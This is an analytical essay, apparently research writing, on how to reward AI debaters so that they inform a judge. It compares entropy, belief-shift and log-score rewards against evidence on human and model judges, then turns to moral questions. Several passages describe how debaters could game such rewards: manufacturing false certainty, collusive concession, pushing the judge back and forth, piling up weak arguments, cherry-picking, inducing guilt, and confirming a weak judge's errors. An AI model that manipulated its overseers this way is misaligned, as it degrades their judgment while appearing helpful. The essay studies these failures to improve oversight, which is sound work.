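Rewards for informing the judge have the same problem. If the judge's credence stays at 0.5, the entropy drop, the belief shift and the change in log score are all zero. If the judge already has a credence of 0.99 in the first answer, the debaters can remove at most 0.08 bits of entropy. Rewarding a debater for raising a good question helps if someone independent will answer it. But if the answer must come from debaters whose statements the judge considers no better than coin flips, the expected information gain is also zero.

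Christiano replied in the same discussion that if nobody challenges a statement with N steps of debate left, the judge should instead assume that its author could have defended it for N steps. Once no steps remain, the judge relies on their own best guess. If the debaters disagree about a sub-claim, they spend the remaining time on it. Under this rule, a debater who justifies its answer beats one who doesn't, and a false justification invites a challenge.

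Christiano accepted that nobody yet knows how much a judge can infer from a statement that would survive N steps. Demski still worried about circular arguments too long for the debate to expose. Christiano thought that a judge who reached the end of such an argument would be very unsure, and should therefore doubt the original claim too.

His reply works better for the win reward than for the alternatives. A judge can give verdicts under a rule adopted for training, whatever they privately believe. But information gain has to be calculated from the judge's credences. Early debaters plainly cannot defend their unchallenged statements, so a judge who assumes those statements are defensible is no longer reporting their own credences. Designers could calculate the reward from these artificial credences, but it would then measure success under the rules of the debate, much as a win reward does.

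### Contributions that favour neither side

All the training results above come from questions with a known answer. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges will find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on value judgments, which have no objective answer. Li and colleagues' protocol may not fit such questions either. If the case for a recall rests on a narrow balance of many considerations, an error about any one of them could reverse it, and under the rules that would count against the debater who made the case. If the case rests on a single premise, such as that the manufacturer's promise to customers was binding, Bob can easily pick that premise out. But the proof assumes that the human judges the premise correctly, and people may disagree about exactly that judgment.

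Even with a perfectly fair judge, the win reward can also fail to reward a useful contribution. Suppose one debater argues for a recall and the other for continued sales. The judge has a credence of 0.45 in each and 0.1 in some third course being right. One debater then points out that the manufacturer could repair the product free of charge in customers' homes, and the judge's credences become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The debater would earn 0.45 bits if the reward were the drop in entropy, or 1.97 bits if it were the shift in belief. The contribution does not improve the debater's chance of winning, because the two sides are still level. If the reward is the judge's credence in the debater's own side, it falls by 0.35.

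Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates each search for evidence for their own side, hoping it will go unanswered, but they similarly have no reason to look for a policy that would make the choice between A and B unnecessary.

In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, allowing draws, an obvious remedy, did no better than training without a critic. Letting the first debater propose any answer works better for the repair example, since it could propose the repairs itself. But it would still have no reason to tell the judge that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh a promise against the cost of keeping it, unless saying so helped its proposal.

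## Whether a more certain judge is a better informed judge

A debater who doesn't mention reasonable disagreement can leave the judge more certain than the evidence justifies. Rewarding debaters for winning encourages this as a side effect, but rewarding them for the realised drop in the judge's entropy encourages it directly, because any gain in certainty increases the reward, whether or not the judge is better informed.

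### Earning the reward without informing the judge

A debater who raises the judge's probability for an answer from 0.5 to 0.95 earns 0.71 bits for reducing uncertainty, whether the answer is true or false. The judge's log score rises by 0.93 bits if the answer is true and falls by 3.32 bits if it is false. Rewarding the belief shift instead would have the same problem, because it equals the reduction in uncertainty when the judge starts at 0.5.

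Two debaters can also both earn rewards if one of them concedes. Suppose Alice argues that the manufacturer knew of the defect, and she has raised the judge's probability that it knew from 0.5 to 0.8, earning 0.28 bits. Bob is assigned to argue that it did not know, and he is right. He can object, which would return the probability to 0.5, or concede, which would raise it to 0.95.

| Bob's reward | If he objects | If he concedes |
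|---|---|---|
| Entropy drop (bits) | −0.28 | +0.44 |
| Belief shift (bits) | +0.32 | +0.14 |
| Change in log score (bits) | +1.32 | −2.00 |
| Change in the judge's credence in his side | +0.30 | −0.15 |

Only the entropy drop gives Bob a reason to concede. The debaters don't have to plan this together, because the second speaker does best by agreeing with the first. Banning concessions would not help much, since Bob could raise a weak objection and let Alice refute it.

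The judge may not notice that both debaters are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako let AI debaters choose their own positions on coding and reasoning questions. When both debaters were wrong, the weaker models judging them tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and they did so more when they read the debate transcripts.

The entropy drop also fails to reward some of the most valuable contributions. A debater who lowers the judge's credence in a false claim from 0.9 to 0.1 earns nothing, even though the belief shift is 2.5 bits and the log score rises by 3.17. A debater who instead raised the credence to 0.99 would earn 0.39 bits for strengthening the mistake. If the correction takes two arguments and the first only lowers the credence to 0.5, the debater who makes the first argument loses 0.53 bits and the one who makes the second gains 0.53, so each has an incentive to leave the first argument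 to the other.

A supporter of the entropy reward could reply that these cases are rare. If the judge weighs evidence properly, claims it gives a credence of 0.95 are true 19 times out of 20, and over many debates the average entropy drop equals the average belief shift. This reply depends on how real judges change their minds, which designers can partly test.

### How much a rational judge's credence should move

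Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, study anyone who revises a probability over time, such as a forecaster. They compare two quantities. If a judge's credences over a debate are p₀, p₁, and so on up to pₙ, then

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − pₙ(1 − pₙ)

Movement adds up every change of mind, while uncertainty reduction depends only on the first and last credences. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the two are equal on average for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, whatever kind of evidence they see. For a single step from q to p, movement minus reduction simplifies to

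(2q − 1)(q − p)

This averages to zero because a rational judge's posteriors average to the prior. Augenblick and Rabin point out that belief shift and the drop in entropy could replace the two squared measures.

The equality can fail badly in a single debate, for example when the judge's credence goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8 again.

| Turn | Credence | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Belief shift (bits) | Entropy drop (bits) |
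|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.28 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.28 | +0.28 |
| Total | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.28 |

A rational judge could follow this path. If a judge hears three independent reports, each with an 80% chance of being right, the judge's beliefs will follow this path or its mirror image in 16% of cases. In 52% of cases all three reports agree, and uncertainty falls by 0.23 while the movement in belief is only 0.11. Averaged over all possible sequences of reports, weighted by probability, the reduction in uncertainty and the movement are both 0.165.

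Rewarding debaters for how much the judge's belief shifts at each turn encourages them to push the judge back and forth. Each further swing down to 0.5 and back adds 0.18 to their joint reward, even though the judge ends up with the same belief as before. A rational judge would soon stop responding, because anyone who expects the next speech to push them back should already have moved. The strategy therefore works best on judges who update badly. If debaters are instead rewarded for the drop in entropy at each turn, the rewards sum to the overall change, so they gain nothing by swinging the judge back and forth. They still have incentives to create false certainty and to concede.

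### Testing a group of judges

Because the equality holds for any kind of evidence, designers can use it to test judges without knowing the right answers or what the judges should have believed, even on questions that never resolve. They record each judge's credence after every turn, subtract the average reduction from the average movement, and divide by the standard error. A large positive result means that the judges change their minds more than their gains in certainty justify, and a large negative result means that they grow certain after too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using this version of the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about a dozen debates like the one in the table.

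Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, price movement came close to equalling the reduction in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid fluctuations. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) used a nationally representative survey and found that movement in people's wage expectations was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Reporting errors also inflate movement, but their simulations suggest that such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

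Models that stand in for human judges may have a similar problem. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested five language models that chose laboratory experiments. All five overreacted to new results, especially the first batch, even after a correction for noise in the measured beliefs.

Which reward fails depends on the type of error the judge makes. Augenblick and Rabin compare four kinds of biased judge with a rational judge who sees the same long series of signals.

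| The judge's error | Movement | Final certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gives new evidence too much weight | Too much | Too much |
| Gives new evidence too little weight | Too little | Too little |
| Gives earlier beliefs too little weight | Too much | Too little |
| Gives earlier beliefs far too much weight | Too little | Too much |

A reward for movement is too high for the first and third kinds of judge, and a reward for certainty is too high for the first and fourth. The third kind, who partly forgets what came before, distorts a movement reward the most. In one simulation with 20 signals, a judge who raised their prior odds to the power 0.75 at each step moved 2.44 times as much as their uncertainty fell. A judge who raised the odds from each new signal to the power 1.25 moved only 1.27 times as much as their uncertainty fell.

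The test can show little about one judge in one debate. If a judge starts at 0.5, the best bound that Augenblick and Rabin prove lets us reject rationality at the usual 5% level only when movement exceeds about 2.07. A judge swinging between 0.5 and 0.8 would need 23 swings to reach that threshold. Too little movement in a single record never proves that the judge is irrational. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and has a tiny chance of making one each day. If he makes none, which happens half the time, a rational observer's credence rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps so small that the total movement is almost zero.

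The test also cannot detect any error in a step that starts from 0.5, because 2q − 1 is then zero, and this gap is a bigger problem for debate. If a judge jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 after any confident speech, the movement and the reduction in uncertainty are both 0.2025, so the test misses the example of false certainty at the start of this section. Adding the true answer to the record as a final credence of 0 or 1 would expose the error, but designers who know the answer could use the log score instead.

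A judge who is consistently wrong can also satisfy the equality, for example by trusting corrupt auditors and updating correctly on that assumption. Opposite errors can also cancel out. In part of the betting data, traders overreacted early in the event and underreacted later, yet movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal overall.

### Weak arguments and strong ones

Whether people overreact or underreact to evidence depends partly on how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely the card was to have come from each. When the decks were almost alike, people treated the card as about twice as strong a clue as it was. When the decks were very different, people reacted too little.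 In the 2023 working paper, the switch from overreaction to underreaction came at clues that point the right way 64% of the time. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but hardly any had used clues that weak.

They explain the pattern by supposing that people can tell which way a clue points but not how strong it is, so they guess that its strength is closer to average than it really is. The same pattern appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chances during a game. The fans gave too much weight to baskets in the first quarter and too little to baskets in the fourth. Prices in betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern. None of these studies involved debates, but a debate judge faces much the same problem, because which side an argument supports is usually obvious and how much it should count is much less so. The explanation does not cover arguments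 so weak that the judge ignores them.

The working paper fits the card results with the formula perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the clue should multiply the odds. Applying this formula to a judge who starts at 0.5 shows what a debater would earn.

| What the debater presents | Credence it justifies | Judge's credence | Entropy drop it justifies (bits) | Entropy drop earned (bits) |
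|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak argument (right 55% of the time) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| One strong argument (right 90% of the time) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Eleven independent weak arguments | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

The eleven weak arguments together provide as much evidence as the strong one but earn the debater twice the reward. A debater trained on this reward would learn to offer many minor points instead of one decisive document. The calculation assumes that the judge reacts to each argument as if it were the only one. In another part of the experiment, people underreacted to the number of clues, which would reduce the difference in reward. Letting judges choose what to hear might not help, because participants who could buy clues bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

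A reward based on the log score would almost remove this incentive. The expected gain would be 0.50 bits for the strong argument and 0.51 bits for the eleven weak ones, because the weak arguments make the judge overconfident and the log score penalizes overconfidence heavily when the judge favors the wrong answer.

### Human judges before and after AI debates

Two studies recorded people's beliefs before and after they read AI debates. The debaters in both were language models that had been prompted to debate but not trained on any of these rewards, so the results show how people respond to debate, but not what debaters would learn from a particular reward.

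Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and in others a single copy, the consultant, argued for a side chosen at random. The judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

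*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested 507 people on less familiar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person saw one exchange, written by Claude Opus 4.5. The table covers those who judged alone and answered the same question before and after seeing the exchange.

| Claims | Format | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
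|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultant | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, but consultancy did not. In the published version of their paper, Rahman and colleagues extend the human study to claims about climate change and report that debate did 4 to 10% better than consultancy across the two topics.

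The second study's improvement is less certain than it looks. Its debate group started ten percentage points less accurate than the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them with other people or with models. After reading, their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%.

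Judges' confidence did not track their accuracy well. In the COVID-19 study, judges were overconfident after both debates and consultancy, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancy.

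In the science and technology study, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 after a debate and from 57 to 73 after a consultancy. If we read these averages as credences, entropy fell by about 0.07 bits with debate and 0.15 with consultancy. A reward for certainty would therefore have favoured consultancy, even though accuracy fell slightly after it. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 17 points to 10 with debate and grew from 6 to 25 with consultancy. High confidence was still some evidence of being right. Among people who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the same sample.

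Debate mostly moved judges toward the right answer. On the science and technology questions, 21% of judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. With a consultant, 20% switched to the right answer and 23% to the wrong one. Most of the improvement from debate came from judges who began with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among judges who began with a true belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

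In the COVID-19 study, debate had its clearest advantage among judges with mainstream views. They abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, and were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics were about 5 points more accurate after debate, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting changes in confidence as well as changes of answer, about 60% of judges in each group moved towards the truth in debates and about half did in consultancies. But mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer became about 10 points more confident after a debate, and 20 points after consultancy. Debaters could earn an entropy reward for those increases in confidence too.

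Consultants can also shift a judge's beliefs without helping the judge learn. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge gave it up about half the time. Each reversal could earn a large reward for belief shift.

The results differ again when models replace people as judges. Rahman and colleagues' persona-based judges, which were models told to imitate the human participants, reached 78.5% accuracy after debates. In the October 2026 experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. The researchers also told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from either a true or a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 91% to 93% among copies given the true belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% among those given the false one, so on average each group moved further towards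 its starting belief. The instructions may have held the models to those beliefs. But if a judge used in training behaved like this, debaters could earn a reward for certainty by confirming its mistakes.

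## Which belief to measure on a moral question

Even a judge who weighs evidence perfectly has many credences, and designers have to choose which one sets the reward. On a factual question the choice is usually obvious. On a moral question, the judge has credences about the verdict, the moral principles behind it and the facts it depends on, and one argument can make the judge surer of one of these and less sure of another. Designers could also base the reward on what the judge would conclude after more reflection, or on the spread of opinion across many judges.

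### The same evidence measured three ways

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether eating fish is wrong. The judge thinks it is wrong if and only if fish feel pain and animal pain matters morally. The judge has a credence of 0.5 in the factual premise that fish feel pain and 0.8 in the principle that animal pain matters morally. If the judge treats the two as independent, the credence in the verdict that eating fish is wrong is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

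One debater then presents evidence that fish feel pain. The judge's credence in this claim rises to 0.9, so their credence in the verdict rises to 0.72. The table compares this evidence with three other things the debater might have presented.

| What the debater presents | Credence that eating fish is wrong | Entropy drop on the factual premise (bits) | On the principle | On the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
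| Evidence that fish feel pain (0.5 to 0.9) | 0.40 to 0.72 | +0.53 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Equally strong evidence that they do not (0.5 to 0.1) | 0.40 to 0.08 | +0.53 | 0 | +0.57 |
| An argument for the principle (0.8 to 0.95) | 0.40 to 0.475 | 0 | +0.44 | −0.03 |
| An argument against the principle (0.8 to 0.5) | 0.40 to 0.25 | 0 | −0.28 | +0.16 |

If the reward is the entropy drop on the verdict, evidence against fish pain earns nearly five times as much as equally strong evidence for it. The judge already thought that eating fish was probably not wrong, so evidence against fish pain makes the judge nearly certain, while evidence for it first has to raise the judge's probability of "wrong" past 0.5. A good argument for the principle earns a slightly negative reward. A debater trained on this reward would learn to attack whichever premise looks weaker, because the verdict is "not wrong" if either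 premise fails.

The belief shifts on the verdict are closer together, at 0.30 bits for the evidence that fish feel pain and 0.38 bits for the evidence that they don't. Rewarding debaters for the question they propose removes the difference. A debater who proposed a study of fish pain that gives the right answer 90% of the time would earn 0.34 bits on the verdict, whatever the study found.

Language models may side with the judge even without such a reward. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* measured models' opinions on subjective questions and gave them a judge persona designed to disagree with those opinions. The models tended to prefer defending the persona's side. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs were rated better in pairwise comparisons of quality. An argument's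 persuasiveness therefore may not reliably measure its quality.

### Facts and principles

A fall in uncertainty about fish pain means the judge knows more about the world. Rewarding it encourages debaters to find evidence, and later events can sometimes confirm the gain. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the facts matter to the verdict. If the judge's credence in the principle were only 0.02, debaters would still earn 0.53 bits for the same evidence, although it would move the verdict only from 0.010 to 0.018. Weighting each premise by its effect on the verdict would prevent this but bring back some of the problems of measuring the verdict.

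Reducing a judge's uncertainty about a principle is useful beyond a single debate, because a judge who becomes surer that animal pain matters can apply that to both chickens and lobsters. It is less clear what could count as evidence for a principle. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, suggests several possibilities, including the testimony of people whose moral judgment seems trustworthy, and a person's own guilt, if they didn't expect to feel it and think guilt tends to indicate wrongdoing.

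A moral theory might also have a track record. Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian, argued for equal rights for women and against punishing homosexual acts, views that are now widely held. Immanuel Kant opposed homosexuality and thought that husbands possess their wives much as they possess objects. Someone who treats these examples as evidence might raise their credence in utilitarianism. Vallinder warns that the examples might be cherry-picked, or might reflect the two men's temperaments more than their theories. A debater rewarded for settling the judge's principles would have a strong incentive to cherry-pick, and to make the judge feel guilty.

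The zero in the table's first row also assumes that evidence about the facts doesn't change the judge's belief in the principle. A judge who is sure that eating fish isn't very wrong might respond to the evidence by doubting the principle instead. Lowering belief in the principle to 0.44 would keep the verdict at 0.40. The debater would then earn 0.53 bits on the factual premise, lose 0.27 on the principle and earn nothing on the verdict. Many moral philosophers think that confident judgments about particular cases can properly count against a principle, so this response may be reasonable even if it looks like an excuse.

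### What the judge would conclude after more reflection

That practice is usually called reflective equilibrium, and Vallinder calls it the nearest thing moral epistemology has to a standard method. In the version the philosopher John Rawls made famous, people start from their judgments about particular cases, leaving out any they made hesitantly, while upset or with something to gain. They look for principles that would explain these judgments, then revise judgments and principles in turn until the two agree. The more demanding "wide" version also requires people to consider rival moral theories and the arguments for each.

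Designers could reward debaters for reducing uncertainty about where reflection would take the judge, much as Hubinger's market making rewards predictions of the judge's final view. Debaters would then have less reason to exploit a passing mood and more reason to point out conflicts between the judge's principles and particular judgments, since reflection would have to resolve them. However, a fall in this kind of uncertainty means only that the judge's considered view is easier to predict. For example, the judge might become certain that their credence in the verdict after reflection would be 0.5, which would leave a full bit of uncertainty about the verdict itself.

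Whoever designs the reward also has to specify how much reflection to imagine, and from what starting point. Critics of reflective equilibrium worry that people never move far from their initial judgments, so two judges who start with different views may still disagree after reflecting. A debater could then earn opposite rewards for the same argument, depending on the judge.

Measuring the considered verdict can also penalise good evidence, if the judge's final view is the standard in Duersch and Catanach's formula. Suppose the evidence on fish pain holds up, but reflection lowers the judge's credence in the principle to about 0.56, so the final credence in the verdict is 0.5. In hindsight, the debater who presented the evidence earns

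0.5 log₂(0.72/0.40) + 0.5 log₂(0.28/0.60) = 0.42 − 0.55 = −0.13 bits.

The debater was right about fish but loses reward because the judge changed their mind about something else. If the reward had measured the judge's belief in the factual premise, the debater would have kept the 0.53 bits.

### The spread of opinion across judges

Using many judges makes the reward depend less on one person's initial beliefs. The judges' combined uncertainty, measured as the entropy of their average credence, equals the average of their individual entropies plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much they disagree.

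| Ten judges' credences in the verdict | Entropy of the average credence (bits) | Average individual entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 and five at 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Suppose the judges start divided, as in the top row. A debater who makes everyone unsure and a debater who converts the five sceptics both remove 0.53 bits of disagreement, so they get the same reward if the reward is the fall in disagreement. If the reward is the fall in average individual entropy, the first debater loses 0.53 bits and the second gets nothing, because the sceptics are as sure of their new view as they were of their old one.

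A reward for reducing disagreement among the judges would encourage debaters to look for reasons that people on both sides accept. That is attractive for moral questions, but judges can also come to agree without getting closer to the truth, for example because they share a prejudice. A panel recruited from a fishing town and a panel of vegetarians might each reach a consensus, but on opposite verdicts.

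### Dividing the answers

Each of these measures needs a hypothesis set, and entropy depends on how finely the set divides the answers. Suppose "wrong" and "not wrong" are equally likely, which gives 1 bit. Now split "wrong" into "wrong because of how people catch the fish" and "wrong however people catch them", at 0.25 each. The entropy becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits,

although the judge knows exactly as much about fish as before.

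Dividing one side's answer more finely increases the reward for arguing the other side. With two answers, a conclusive argument for either side removes 1 bit of uncertainty. With three, a conclusive argument for "not wrong" removes 1.5 bits, but a conclusive argument for "wrong" that doesn't cover fishing methods removes only 0.5, because it leaves two equally likely answers.

The belief shift avoids this problem because it is 1 bit for either argument under either list. Expected information gain avoids it too, since 1.5 and 0.5 bits average to 1. But under both rewards, the list still determines what counts as worth discussing. A check that settled whether eating fish, if wrong, is wrong because of fishing methods would have an expected gain of 0.5 bits with three answers and zero with two.

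Who draws up the list therefore matters. If designers did, they would decide in advance which moral distinctions count. A judge would leave out whatever they had not thought of. Debaters could add distinctions that are easy to settle and collect the reward for settling them. The danger is greater if every answer starts equally likely, as in Kriz and colleagues' system for training a questioner, because splitting "wrong" into two answers would raise its total credence from 1/2 to 2/3 before anyone had argued for it.

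Moral theories are easy to split in this way. Vallinder points out that even a simple form of utilitarianism has many versions, depending on what counts as pleasure and how to measure it. An independent party could set the list of theories before the debate, which would at least stop debaters from adjusting it to suit their arguments.

### Options nobody had listed

A fixed list of answers can't include one that nobody has thought of. Suppose the judge has credence 0.6 that the right course is to keep eating fish and 0.4 that it is to give fish up. A debater then mentions fish meat grown from cells, without any animal that could feel pain. The judge had never heard of it, and their credences become 0.3 for continuing to eat fish, 0.2 for giving it up and 0.5 for switching to cell-grown fish.

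With the new option included, the judge's entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.49 bits, so a debater rewarded for reducing it would lose 0.51 bits of reward. The belief shift is infinite if we treat the judge's earlier credence in the new option as zero. If we compare only the two original options, we measure no shift, because the judge's credences in them are still in a ratio of three to two.

Philosophers call this awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two forms. In refinement, someone divides an existing possibility more finely, as when a filmgoer realises that a French film might use easy or difficult French. In expansion, someone recognises a new possibility, as when a filmgoer who had considered only thrillers and comedies realises that the film might be a drama. Bayes' rule covers neither, because it only shifts credence among possibilities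 the person already has in mind.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities, as they do in the example. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require this. They describe someone who sees their partner enter a best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposedly working late. The person becomes convinced the two are having an affair, until another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise birthday party. The new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to the two simply being warm friends. A refinement can also change relative probabilities. If the filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner prefers simple films, and associates simple language with thrillers, then realising that language can be simple makes a thriller more likely.

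Designers cannot easily say how the judge's other credences should change when the judge becomes aware of a new option, because there is no agreed rule. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew finds that arguments that all support the same response to new evidence can be used to support several responses to becoming aware of new options.

The obvious remedy is to include a catch-all answer, "something else", from the start, but the reward then depends heavily on the judge's initial credence in it, which the judge has little basis for choosing. If the judge had given it a credence of 0.1, with the rest divided three to two as before, the belief shift would be 0.74 bits. With a credence of 0.01, it would be 2.33 bits. Vallinder reports a more basic objection, that people would have to assign a probability to a proposition they do not understand.

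DeGroot's measure of the value of a message works better here because it needs only the judge's new credences, so nobody has to invent an earlier credence for the debater's suggestion. If the judge earns a point for picking the right course, switching to the new product has an expected payoff of 0.5 and carrying on has an expected payoff of 0.3. The suggestion is worth the difference, 0.2 points.

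Moral arguments often work by introducing possibilities the listener had not considered. In a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, you wake up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Vallinder argues that people who have never met this case have no credence about whether they must stay connected. They form a judgment when they hear it, and that judgment may unsettle principles they had accepted for years. He concludes that any probabilistic account of reflective equilibrium has to allow for this awareness growth. A reward calculated from a fixed list of possibilities might give nothing for Thomson's example or might penalise it.

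### Arguments that contain no new evidence

Many moral arguments only show what follows from things the judge already believes. Suppose the judge has credences of 0.9 that fish feel pain and 0.8 that animal pain matters, treats them as independent, and has never combined them. When asked about eating fish, the judge still answers 0.40. A debater who points out that 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72 has provided no evidence about fish or morality. An ideal reasoner would already have been at 0.72, so a reward calculated for such a reasoner would be zero, as it would be for any mathematical proof.

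To give this debater any credit, designers need a model of judges who have not worked everything out. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for credences that change through thinking alone. For example, a chess program's estimate that White is winning changes as it searches, although the rules and the position already determine the answer. The philosopher Ian Hacking had proposed a related idea in 1967, that a person's credences should be coherent relative to what that person has so far recognised as possible, rather than to everything that logic permits. On this view, a judge can reasonably be unsure of a logical truth, and a proof can inform them by ruling out something they had thought possible.

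Such credences work in the formulas, but they produce odd rewards for proofs. Suppose a conclusion holds only if four steps are all valid, and the judge gives each step an independent 0.8 chance of being valid. The judge's credence in the conclusion starts at 0.41 and reaches 1 after verifying all four.

| Step the debater justifies | Credence in the conclusion | Entropy drop (bits) | Change in log score (bits) |
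|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 to 0.51 | −0.02 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 0.51 to 0.64 | +0.06 | +0.32 |
| 3 | 0.64 to 0.80 | +0.22 | +0.32 |
| 4 | 0.80 to 1 | +0.72 | +0.32 |

The entropy drop gives most of the reward to whoever supplies the last step, whereas the log score divides it equally. A complete proof settles a logical question, so the log score can be used on that question even when the moral verdict will never be settled.

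Allowing for limited reasoners also makes it possible to reward fallacies. An ideal judge gives no reward for a valid proof or a fallacy, but a judge who can learn from a proof they could not have found can also mistake a fallacy for one. It is hard to predict what such a judge will learn, too. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* sketches a proof that when a listener hears a series of remarks from a speaker, the listener's beliefs cannot simultaneously be computable, avoid outright contradictions, cover a rich range of hypotheses and include the belief that the speaker is honest. Designers who want a computable model of a judge listening to a trusted debater would have to accept outright contradictions or a narrower range of hypotheses.

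### Information that a limited judge can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, take a different approach that leaves out the judge's credences about logic. In their example, an opponent's encrypted messages contain all the information in the originals for a reader with unlimited computing power, but are nearly useless to anyone else until someone decrypts them.

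Xu and colleagues represent a limited reader by a set of prediction methods, V, that the reader is able to use. Let Y be the answer and X the message. The uncertainty H_V(Y) is the lowest average value of −log₂(probability given to the right answer) that any method in V achieves without the message. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average that any method in V achieves with it. The usable information is the difference:

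I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. The average is never negative, because the reader must always be able to ignore the message. But as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, the value for a single message can be negative if the reader would have predicted better without it.

Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase when a message is processed. *Data Checklist* (2024) stresses that processing creates no new information but makes existing information easier to use. Much of what debaters do fits this description. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that people can often put two or three stored facts together but fail with seven or eight, and that standard Bayesian models treat everything a person knows as instantly accessible. A debater who condensed eight facts about fish farming into one clear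 comparison would provide usable information, even if the judge already knew all eight.

Xu and colleagues also prove that sample data can give reliable estimates of usable information, as long as V is not too complex. Applying this to debate is difficult because the formula assumes that the reader uses the best method in V, which a real judge may not do, and that messages come from a stable source, whereas a debater in training keeps changing what it says. A more serious difficulty on moral questions is that the calculation compares predictions with right answers. This could work for facts about fish, but for the verdict, designers would have to replace right answers with something like people's later opinions. The reward would then measure how well a message helps the judge predict those opinions.

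### Whether moral judgments have credences

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 assumes that a moral principle can have a probability in the same sense as a fact about fish. Cognitivists, who think that moral judgments are beliefs, can easily accept this. Vallinder examines the main arguments that credences should obey the laws of probability. Two of these are that people whose credences break the laws would accept bets that together guarantee a loss, and that such credences are needlessly inaccurate. He finds that the arguments mostly apply to moral claims if cognitivism is true, and leaves open whether they work otherwise.

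Expressivists think moral judgments express attitudes more like desires than beliefs. Michael Smith objected that this leaves no room for moral uncertainty. People can be almost certain that something is a minor wrong, or unsure whether something else is a major one. Moral judgments therefore vary in both certainty and importance, and a desire has only one strength, which can't represent both.

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, replies that one attitude can be directed at another. He borrows the attitude of "being for" something from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. On this account, someone nearly certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming it weakly, while someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for blaming it strongly.

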